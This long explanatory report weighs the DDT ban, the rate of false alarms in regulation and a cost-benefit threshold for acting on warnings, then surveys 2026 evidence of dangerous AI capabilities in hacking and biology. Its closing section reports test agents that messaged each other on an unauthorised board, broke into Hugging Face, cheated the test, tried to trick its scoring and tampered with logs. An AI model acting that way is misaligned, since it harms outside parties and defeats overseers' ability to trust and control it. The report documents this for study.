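In the 2000s some American conservatives and libertarians blamed Carson and the ban for millions of deaths, mostly of African children. Environment & Society Portal's *Industrial and Agricultural Interests Fight Back* traces how the accusation spread through magazines, think tanks and a Michael Crichton novel in which a character says the ban killed more people than Hitler. Conis adds that some malaria specialists were asking for more DDT at the same time, for medical reasons. They were arguing about what worked in particular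 places, and could be right even if the larger accusation was wrong.

The American order could not have stopped malaria programmes directly, because it did not restrict exports or public health uses. Much of the exported DDT went to malaria control, with the American aid agency and the United Nations among the main buyers. Exports fell from 114 million pounds in 1962–63 to about 35 million by 1972, before the order took effect, which suggests that the decline had other causes. In 1969, WHO had given up its campaign to eradicate malaria worldwide, which had never covered most of tropical Africa, where the disease kills the most people.

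Resistance was one reason for the retreat. By the early 1970s many malaria mosquitoes could survive DDT, partly because farmers had used so much of it. Several countries still sprayed houses with it, and WHO endorsed the practice again in 2006, so the Environment & Society Portal overstates the change when it says that WHO stopped using DDT against malaria. But resistance undermines the accusation, because DDT would have stopped working in some places even if the United States had kept it legal. Restricting its use on crops in malarial countries would have helped to keep it effective, but whether American farmers sprayed their cotton made no difference to mosquitoes in India.

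A more careful version of the charge is that the ban turned opinion against DDT abroad. Thomas Jukes predicted this in 1971, arguing that a worldwide prejudice against the chemical would wreck the malaria campaign. Officials in affected countries had similar fears. *DDT, Health, and Environment*, a defence of DDT from that time, describes a 1969 meeting in Nepal at which delegates from eleven tropical countries, with a combined population of over 700 million, asked for DDT use to continue.

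This is partly true, since some Western donors did come to prefer bed nets and other insecticides. Giving up DDT could also do harm. After South Africa replaced it with pyrethroids in 1996, a mosquito resistant to pyrethroids returned, and malaria cases rose several-fold until the government brought DDT back in 2000. But South Africa made that decision itself, 24 years after the American ban, and was able to reverse it. The Stockholm Convention, the treaty that restricts persistent chemicals worldwide, also permits DDT for disease control.

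Pressure against DDT may well have led to some deaths. Putting the number in the millions requires assuming that the American order caused most of that pressure, that mosquitoes would have stayed vulnerable to DDT, that poor countries could have paid for regular spraying, and that no other method would have worked as well. The dates and export figures are evidence against the first assumption, and mosquitoes' resistance to DDT is evidence against the second.

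### What an earlier ban would have saved

The Department of Agriculture could have started cancellation cases in May 1964, when Congress ended protest registration. If those cases had taken as long as the real one, which ran from January 1971 to the end of 1972, the ban would have begun in the spring of 1966. Based on the yearly figures, this would have prevented the use of roughly 200 million pounds of DDT, about 15 percent of the total. The estimate is optimistic about what an earlier ban would have achieved, because in 1964 nobody yet had the eggshell evidence that later justified ending nearly all uses.

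An earlier ban would also have cost farmers more. They treated two to three times as many acres of cotton with DDT in 1964 as in 1971, and had fewer substitutes. If the cost rose in line with the acreage, it would have been roughly $20 million a year, still small compared with the value of the crop.

With earlier action, the western peregrines, as well as ospreys and other fish-eating birds, would probably have declined less and recovered sooner. Most of these losses proved reversible, though the peregrines needed years of expensive help. The eastern peregrines had disappeared within two years of *Silent Spring*, so only action in the 1950s could have saved them.

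The DDT in the soil was the hardest thing to undo. In one Oregon orchard 40 percent of it remained after 20 years, and in a New York vineyard 22 percent remained after 24 years. At those rates, half of what a farmer sprayed in 1970 might still have been there in the early 1980s. Some of the missing DDT had evaporated or washed into rivers rather than breaking down. Arizona stopped farm use in 1969, and four years later scientists could barely detect any decline in the DDT in its soils.

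A ban on farm use could not have prevented all the contamination. Scientists have recently found large deposits of DDT dumped off the Californian coast decades ago, which Conis says seem to be linked to disease in sea lions. By the late 1960s, American factories made far more DDT for export than for home use, and even an early ban on spraying American crops would have let them keep producing it.

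## How likely must a warning be before acting beats waiting?

The DDT case cannot show how often early warnings prove right. People still study it because Carson's warning about wildlife was largely correct, but they have forgotten many mistaken warnings from the same years. Because of this selection bias, the remembered cases are not a fair sample. An official in 1962 could not know which of many warnings would prove true, and an official who hears one about AI today faces the same uncertainty.

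The best-known collections of such cases share the bias. The European Environment Agency published its first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* in 2001, and every case in it was a missed warning, where evidence of danger existed and nobody took preventive action. Hansen and Tickner recall in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, that the editors of the first volume asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake and received none they thought suitable. A book of missed warnings is good evidence that waiting can do harm, but it cannot show how often acting early would have been a mistake.

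### How often do warnings prove wrong?

A false alarm is a warning that led to restrictions and later proved wrong. Hansen and Tickner looked for false alarms by searching the literature and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. DDT was among them because critics, including the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, had described it that way.

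Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the suspected danger and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the danger did not exist. They defined high confidence as 67 percent or more. Only four cases met both conditions. The table counts the verdicts in their full list.

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
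| Nobody regulated | 11 |
| The critics had considered only part of the danger | 7 |
| The dispute was about trading one risk for another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms are an odd group. Two of them did not lead to any restrictions. In 1976 the American government vaccinated people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and in 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a crop disease to do more damage than it did. The third was the Food and Drug Administration's reluctance to let companies sterilise food with radiation.

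The fourth, saccharin, is the closest to DDT. The sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, so from 1977 it had to carry a warning label, but most scientists now think that the mechanism does not operate in people. The mouse tumours in the DDT hearing were similar evidence, and nobody could have known from them alone whether DDT would cause cancer in people too.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk, went further when it publicised the volume, calling precaution "nearly always beneficial". The counts do not support so strong a claim, mainly because 32 cases are undecided. Leaving aside the smaller groups, Hansen and Tickner found 28 real dangers and 4 false alarms, so one in eight of these warnings was wrong. If every undecided warning also proved wrong, the share would be 36 out of 64, or 56 percent. That assumption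 is extreme, but it shows how much the error rate depends on the undecided cases. Even where the danger was real, the measure officials chose may have cost more than it was worth.

Their standard also makes false alarms hard to confirm, because showing that something is harmless takes far more evidence than leaving the question open. Hansen and Tickner themselves mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer.

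Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected more sharply that the journal article behind the count had labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real". In that article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had, he said, sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a measurement and sometimes taken a statistical association as proof of cause. If Cox is right, some of the 28 belong with the 32. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they stand by the finding that confirmed false alarms are rare.

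A better sample comes from Edward Lawless, who in 1977 published a list of technologies that had caused public controversy in the United States between 1948 and 1971. A generation later, Allan Mazur of Syracuse University checked how 31 of those cases had turned out. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a magazine review of Mazur's book, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not, so about 42 percent were mistaken. Lawless drew up the list before many of the answers were known, which removes much of the selection bias. But with only 31 cases, chance could move the figure by about 17 percentage points either way. Some of the mistaken warnings may have led to no restrictions, so 42 percent is not strictly a rate of false alarms.

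The two studies sometimes classify the same event differently. In 1959 officials warned that cranberries might contain a cancer-causing weedkiller. Mazur counts this as a mistaken warning, while Hansen and Tickner count it as undecided.

Mazur also looked for signs that could have separated true warnings from mistaken ones at the time. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government agent or a campaign group, and when they appeared alone rather than among other health scares. The amount of news coverage made no difference. Both signs counted against *Silent Spring*, since Carson was writing as a citizen and her readers had just lived through the cranberry scare and the thalidomide disaster. But much of her evidence came from government biologists, so it is unclear whether Mazur's test should count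 Carson or the biologists as the source.

Both studies cover only warnings that grew into public disputes, leaving out the many worries that scientists raised and dropped without anyone else hearing of them. A new warning with little evidence behind it may therefore be much less likely to be true than either study suggests.

### A threshold for acting

A warning can be more likely false than true and still deserve action. It depends on how much the action costs and how much harm it would prevent. Suppose a regulator can either restrict a product now or wait until the evidence is clearer. Let

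- p be the probability that the warning is true,
- C be the cost of the restriction while the evidence matures,
- H be the harm that the restriction would prevent in that time if the warning is true.

The regulator pays C in either case but prevents H only if the warning is true. On average, then,

gain from acting now = p × H − C

This is positive when

p > C ÷ H

Acting on a warning beats waiting when the warning's chance of being true exceeds the threshold probability C/H, the cost of the restriction divided by the harm it would prevent. If a restriction costs a tenth as much as the harm it would prevent, the regulator should act on any warning with more than a 10 percent chance of being true.

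C and H cover only the waiting period, because the rule assumes that the regulator will eventually learn the truth and then do the right thing. For DDT, H would be the damage from the pesticide that Americans used between the warning and the ban, not from all thirty years of use. H includes only harm that the restriction would prevent, so it is smaller, and the threshold is higher, if people evade the ban or it comes too late to save the birds.

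The swine flu programme is a useful test because its costs are on record. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the flu of 1918, and one of them died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. By Hansen and Tickner's figures, the milder of the two previous pandemics, in 1968, had killed about 33,000 people and cost $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a loss that size, it was worth $135 million as long as the chance of such a pandemic was above about 7 percent. The final cost, including lawsuits, was probably nearer $225 million, which raises the threshold to about 12 percent.

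Scientists at the time had reason to think the chance of an epidemic was higher than that, since every new strain until then had caused a major epidemic. So the decision to vaccinate may have been sound even though the alarm was false, and Hansen and Tickner also doubt that it was an overreaction. But the calculation leaves out deaths on both sides. By mid-December 1976 health officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease was more common among vaccinated people, and the government stopped the programme.

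The rule makes several assumptions that are hard to meet in real cases. C and H must be in the same units, which is difficult when C is the price of cotton and H is the loss of falcons. The rule treats C as a single figure, although C for ending DDT use included extra poisonings from the insecticides that replaced it. It also adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them, so it leaves out Carson's complaint that people were bearing a risk others had chosen for them.

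The rule also treats a warning as either true or false. The economist Talbot Page simplified in the same way, classing chemicals as either causing cancer or not and comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. The National Academies called this a useful way to see why society should balance those costs, but added that real problems are seldom so clear-cut. A substance may be slightly dangerous, or dangerous only to some species. H is then a range of possible harms, each with its own probability, and the regulator has to add them up.

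Finally, the rule uses only averages, so a 1-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths counts as no worse than one certain death. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses those figures in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) and thinks such a risk deserves extremely serious attention and a lot of money. Anyone who agrees would have to give very large harms extra weight in H, which lowers the threshold.

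### An invented example

The probability p should change as evidence comes in. Suppose 5 percent of warnings of a certain kind are true, and a study produces a finding that is four times as likely if the warning is true, appearing for 80 percent of true warnings and 20 percent of false ones. Of 1,000 such warnings, 50 are true and 950 are false, so the finding appears for 40 true warnings and 190 false ones. A warning with this finding therefore has a 40 in 230 chance of being true, or about 17 percent.

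The regulator has two options besides waiting. A full ban costs 10 (say, in millions of dollars) and prevents harm of 100 if the warning is true. A partial measure, such as ending only the most harmful uses, costs 2 and prevents 60. If the warning has a 17.4 percent chance of being true, the ban gains 7.4 on average and the partial measure gains 8.4, so both beat waiting and the partial measure is slightly better.

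Suppose the finding is weaker, only 1.5 times as likely if the warning is true as if it is false. The probability that the warning is true then rises from 5 percent to only about 7 percent. At that probability, the ban loses 2.7 on average, but the partial measure still gains 2.4.

| Probability that the warning is true | Average gain from the ban | Average gain from the partial measure |
|---|---|---|
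| 5% (before any new evidence) | −5.0 | 1.0 |
| 7.3% (weak evidence) | −2.7 | 2.4 |
| 17.4% (stronger evidence) | 7.4 | 8.4 |
| 20% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 40.0 | 28.0 |

The ban beats doing nothing once the probability passes 10 percent, but it beats the partial measure only above 20 percent. This is because the ban costs 8 more than the partial measure and prevents 40 more, and 8 is a fifth of 40. A regulator who compares the ban only with inaction will therefore ban too early. Rejecting the ban at 7 percent and then doing nothing is also a mistake, because the partial measure was worth taking even before the study came out.

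The result depends heavily on the starting figure of 5 percent. If only 1 percent of such warnings are true, the stronger finding raises the probability to just under 4 percent, and the partial measure is barely worth taking. If the starting figure were Mazur's 58 percent, the same finding would raise it to about 85 percent, and the ban would be the clear choice. Because of selection bias, someone who judges a new warning by DDT, asbestos and other famous cases will start with too high a figure and conclude that almost any evidence justifies a ban.

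These numbers favor the partial measure, since it prevents more than half the harm for a fifth of the cost. That is plausible where a few uses cause most of the damage, as with spraying elms where robins feed. It is less plausible for a substance that spreads everywhere, as DDT did.

### What waiting is worth

Waiting can have a value that the simple rule leaves out. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered the decision to develop a piece of land. An owner who leaves the land wild this year can still build on it next year, but cannot restore it after building. If new information might show that the land is worth more wild, keeping the choice open has value in itself. Economists call this quasi-option value. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines it in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis as the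 value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Quasi-option value requires uncertainty, a step that nobody can undo, and a chance to learn more.

Both sides of a dispute over regulation can use this argument, because both the harm and the costs of the rule may be irreversible. The OECD guidance notes that a policy can force people to buy equipment with only one use, and that they cannot recover the money if the policy changes.

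The invented example shows how much this matters. The ban cost 10 on the assumption that the regulator could lift it if the warning proved false. Suppose instead that nobody can lift it, and that it costs another 30 in later years. If the warning is true, the regulator would have wanted the ban in those years anyway, so the extra 30 is a loss only if the warning is false. The average gain becomes

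100p − 10 − 30(1 − p)

and the threshold rises from 10 percent to about 31 percent. At 17 percent, the ban that used to gain 7.4 now loses 17.4.

An irreversible harm, by contrast, lowers the threshold. If the damage done while the regulator waits will last for decades, H has to include all of it. If this raises H from 100 to 250 and the ban can still be lifted, the threshold falls to 4 percent.

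For DDT, this comparison favoured acting early, because EPA could make exceptions to the ban but nobody could remove the pesticide from the soil. The main doubt is about opinion abroad, because a ban can give a product a reputation for danger that may last longer than the ban itself.

Other rules have proved harder to undo. Hansen and Tickner think regulators can usually correct a false alarm quickly, as they did within about a year for swine flu. But the Food and Drug Administration withdrew its permission for irradiated bacon in 1968, and new approvals came only in the 1980s. Many consumers still did not want the food. A regulator who plans to correct a mistake later should set a review date, because reviews do not happen automatically.

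The argument for waiting also depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. This is often false for a new technology, because people learn about its effects by using it. Ratcliffe could find thin eggshells only because wild birds had already taken in DDT for twenty years. If governments had kept DDT off farms from the start, they would have spared the birds, but nobody would have seen the effect in the wild. Feeding trials on captive ducks, however, required no spraying. A regulator who could get the same information from such trials would have had less reason to let spraying continue.

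Waiting is also worth nothing if nobody looks, and for years nobody thought to weigh the museum eggs.

In the swine flu case, one member of the committee that advised on vaccines suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. If the sign came early enough, this would have kept most of the protection and avoided most of the side effects. Officials who discussed the idea during a break in the meeting thought the sign would come too late. In 1957 the flu had arrived early, and only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the large outbreaks began.

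The officials' reasoning was defensible, but it grew weaker as evidence came in. British researchers gave the swine flu virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and an American study of monkeys also pointed to a mild disease. Both results suggested that an epidemic was less likely and would do less harm. Six volunteers were too few to settle the matter, but the results gave officials a reason to reconsider storing the vaccine. According to its director, the disease-control agency reconsidered the programme three times, but it stopped the programme only after the reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome.

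### When nobody can estimate the probability

A regulator often has no good figure for p or H. Ruckelshaus, for example, called the chance that DDT caused cancer in people "remote and unquantifiable".

A regulator does not always need a precise probability. In the invented example, the partial measure is worth taking if the probability is above 3.3 percent, so an expert who puts it at 5 percent and one who puts it at 50 percent should both support the measure, though they would disagree about the ban. A regulator can therefore start by looking for measures that are worth taking at every probability serious experts propose.

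It can also help to ask how much harm a ban would have to prevent, if the warning were true, to justify its cost. A ban on DDT in the mid-1960s might have cost farmers roughly $20 million a year. If officials thought the warning had an even chance of being true, the ban was worth it as long as it would prevent more than $40 million of harm a year. At a one in ten chance, it had to prevent more than $200 million. Few people could have put a dollar value on the eagles and ospreys, but many could have said whether they were worth more or less than these amounts.

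Where even this is impossible, some writers recommend the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the worst outcome is a loss of 100 from doing nothing, 42 from the partial measure (2 from the measure itself plus 40 from the harm it does not prevent), and 10 from the ban. The rule favors the ban, however unlikely the warning is to be true. This is reasonable if the regulator knows nothing about the probability, but that is rare. The rule would also reject the ban if someone described a bad enough outcome of it, such as a malaria epidemic, and an imaginative critic can nearly always describe one.

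### The precautionary principle and its critics

The precautionary principle is the best-known policy for acting under this kind of uncertainty, but it has no single wording. Governments adopted a weak version in the Rio Declaration at a 1992 United Nations conference. Under that version, where damage may be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A stronger version, the Wingspread Declaration, came out of a 1998 meeting of scientists, officials and environmentalists. It applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

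The weak version rules out only a requirement that p be 100 percent before acting, while the strong version sets the threshold close to zero, whatever the restriction costs.

Sunstein objects to the strong version. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he argues that it "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", because restrictions create risks too. A rule may take away something that protects people. Strict testing, for example, keeps unsafe drugs off the market but also delays drugs that would have saved lives. A rule may also push people towards a dangerous substitute, as when a country that gives up nuclear power burns more coal. And a costly rule makes people poorer, which tends to make them less healthy. Sunstein cites estimates that regulation leads to one extra death for every $7 million to $50 million it costs, though he notes that the link is disputed. If any possible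 risk is enough to rule out an activity, these risks rule out the restriction as well.

The choice between DDT and methyl parathion fits this description. Ruckelshaus had to judge which risk was worse, and a strong precautionary principle would not have helped him because it would have ruled out both pesticides.

Sunstein thinks a ban on DDT was probably justified in rich countries but would do harm in some poor ones, where DDT was the cheapest and most effective weapon against malaria. Both can be true because the threshold depends on C. The evidence about DDT is the same everywhere, but C is far higher in a country where a ban would lead to malaria deaths, so only a much greater danger would justify a complete ban there. The American order avoided this problem by exempting public health uses and exports.

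Sunstein argues that so many people find the strong version of the precautionary principle helpful, even if it gives no guidance, because they look at only some of the risks. People feel losses more than missed gains, so the harm from a new chemical counts for more than its benefit. They also judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind. DDT comes to mind easily, and this is another way a famous case can distort people's judgment of a new one.

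Defenders of the principle reply that officials already lean toward waiting. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* blames businesses that would bear the short-term costs and scientists who want very strong evidence before accepting a causal link. Hansen and Tickner add that an agency has its own reasons for not confirming a danger, because the public will then expect action and the industry may sue. The Department of Agriculture was slow to use its 1964 powers against DDT, which supports their argument.

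Sunstein accepts part of this reply, calling the weak version "unobjectionable and important" because some people demand certainty before they will spend anything. But a bias towards waiting is a reason to correct the estimates of p, C and H, and a principle that ignores C would replace one bias with another. The courts took a better approach to DDT, with a low bar for opening proceedings and a weighing of risks and benefits before the final decision.

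Aaron Wildavsky rejected precaution more thoroughly. *Risk and Safety*, which he wrote with Adam Wildavsky, contrasts two strategies. Anticipation tries to prevent harm, and it works only if officials know what will go wrong, how likely it is and what would stop it. The Wildavskys think officials seldom know all this. Resilience means building up wealth, knowledge and organisation so that society can recover from harms nobody foresaw. In *Searching for Safety*, Aaron Wildavsky agrees that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but holds that learning from mistakes usually makes people safer.

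This argument is good when mistakes are small and show up quickly. A farmer whose new insecticide fails to kill the boll weevil finds out in one season and switches to a different product. With DDT, the most important mistake went unnoticed for twenty years and affected several species across two continents. By the time anyone could learn from it, much of the damage had been done. Resilience did help with the repair, since the peregrine breeding programme depended on money and skill that a poorer country might not have had.

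The weak version of the principle remains, and Sunstein suggests applying it by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and stronger evidence still might justify controls. This follows from the threshold, because research and disclosure usually cost much less than a ban, so a lower probability justifies them. By this standard, the field trials of 1945 already justified regular checks on sprayed land. Hansen and Tickner warn, however, against letting research replace other measures, because a study by itself does not reduce the danger.

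## What early evidence is there of dangerous AI capabilities, and who disputes it?

As of December 2026, evidence of dangerous AI capabilities comes from tests of what models can do, experiments on how much they help people, and incidents in which they did things nobody had asked for. The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. For biological weapons, the results depend heavily on whether people work at a computer or in a laboratory.

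Most of this evidence concerns frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Many can work as agents, which run programs, visit websites and carry out long tasks with little or no supervision.

### Breaking into simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models before and after release, has tracked their hacking ability since 2023. It first questioned the models, then gave them puzzles in which they had to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview, made by the American company Anthropic, solved 73 percent of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

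Each puzzle tests one skill, but a real attack requires dozens of steps across many computers, so AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Mythos Preview failed on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. But it got stuck on the ordinary computers, so the failure is only weak evidence about whether it could attack the equipment.

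A month later, a newer version of the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. The longer trend is clearer. In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months. The newest models then exceeded that pace, though The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* notes that this may have been a single jump and not a new trend.

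AISI had deliberately left a way into The Last Ones, and nobody was defending it, so AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. To find out more, it spent five months building Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research and has no deliberate way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, helped review its design.

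The AI Security Institute published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The table lists them alongside the results of the earlier tests.

| Reported | Model | Simulated network | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones, weakly defended | 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
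| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower, with industrial equipment | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Zero Energy, hardened | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing, and GPT-6 Astra about 43 hours and $429. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the Institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unbeaten for much longer. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

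The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, so its true success rate under these conditions is very likely above three-quarters. How much this means for real companies depends on the test conditions, which AISI discusses at length in its technical report. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main ones. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit a model's help with hacking. Automated protection was running, but no security staff were watching or responding. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services, and its software lacked the latest security updates. AISI had also disabled one standard protection because it did not work well inside the simulation.

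A setup error by AISI also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold. The next version will separately test starting from outside the network and starting from inside it, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The head start and the missing defenders are probably the test's most important limits. The test is good evidence that the models can take over a hardened network once they are partly inside and nobody is trying to stop them. It is weak evidence about whether they could get in from outside, and no evidence about whether they could avoid a security team. But AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve them.

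In September, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for security risks, had been more reassuring about hardened systems. It concluded that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems but had not succeeded against "fully hardened targets". The model was also little better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection, at 52 percent against 51. AISI's later result does not refute this, since the two organisations used different targets. But "hardened" has no fixed meaning, and a regulator who relied on only one of the assessments would have got a different impression of the model depending on which one it was.

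OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level on its scale. It defines this level partly as the ability to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. AISI says its results support the rating. The NCSC went further on the same day. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) states that progress in frontier models changes the calculation of risk for every organisation. This inference from the tests is reasonable for an agency whose job is to prepare people for attacks, but the tests did not measure attacks on real organisations.

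### What attackers have done so far

Reports of real attacks lag behind test results. In June the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI could transform hacking within months. In late September software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In early November the NCSC's chief executive predicted an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but experts still had not observed one (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

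Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks carried out with the help of AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency did not treat this as a new kind of threat because the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that gave them only what a typical attacker could already obtain. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, but also noisy and easy to detect. The agency thought ordinary good security practice could have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

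The NCSC attributed much of the rise to freely available hacking software combined with either cheap open models, which anyone can download, or illegally resold access to other models. The rise therefore confirms an older and more modest prediction, that AI would let attackers do familiar things at a larger scale, but not what AISI found in Zero Energy. Nobody has published evidence of criminals using a model like GPT-6.2 Astra to take over a well-defended company without human help. That evidence may take time to appear, since OpenAI released the model only in November and limited its help with hacking.

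### Can AI help a novice make a biological weapon?

No test can safely measure whether an AI model helps someone make a weapon, so researchers measure something close to it. In an uplift study, they give some people access to AI and others only ordinary sources, then compare how well the two groups do.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a real laboratory. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen group could use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The others could use the internet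 but no AI models.

In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group. This difference, on the main question Hong and colleagues had fixed in advance, was not statistically significant. But so few people finished that the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or making it more than two and a half times as high.

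The smaller measures mostly favoured AI. At keeping cells alive, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

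The participants' experience helps explain the modest effect. The models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful source. During the trial, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Work at a computer gave a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) compared novices with AI to novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, and the true figure is probably between 2.6 and 6.9. They also beat experts using only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the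 novices were not getting the most out of them.

Amazon tested whether an AI model helps people with a little scientific training plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). Some participants wrote plans with the model, some used an ordinary search engine, and some wrote a plan without AI and then revised it with AI. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The model's instructions sometimes earned ratings as high as an expert's, but Amazon confirmed a material improvement in participants' plans only for radiological attacks.

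| Study | What people did | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory work | Internet without AI | No significant difference in completion |
| Zhang | Biology problems on a computer | Internet without AI | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Gupta and colleagues | Written attack plans | Search engine | Confirmed improvement only for radiological plans |

These results are consistent if AI is good at supplying information but much worse at replacing practice. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) draws this conclusion and describes hands-on skill as a significant remaining barrier for non-experts. It adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. All three studies focused on people with little or no training, so they may have missed the users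 AI helps most.

None of these studies observed an attack or anyone intending one. The link between better answers and more attacks is inferred, and it depends on how many people would try, how many of them lack only what AI can supply, and whether the safeguards on released models would stop them. The null result of Hong and colleagues may understate the current risk, because it concerns models from mid-2025 and several generations of stronger models have come out since.

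### Agents that attacked real systems

The incidents of 2026 are evidence of how models behave when unsupervised, and some caused real damage. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately but exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

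The agents seem to have been trying to do well on the test. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a short summary under the same title that they found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

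The messages and the break-in are documented. The motive is inferred, but the inference is fairly well supported because the investigators examined the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. It is much less certain whether similar agents would do something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to study this after serious incidents, along with whether particular rounds of training had reinforced the behaviour. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, compared with the six days at OpenAI.

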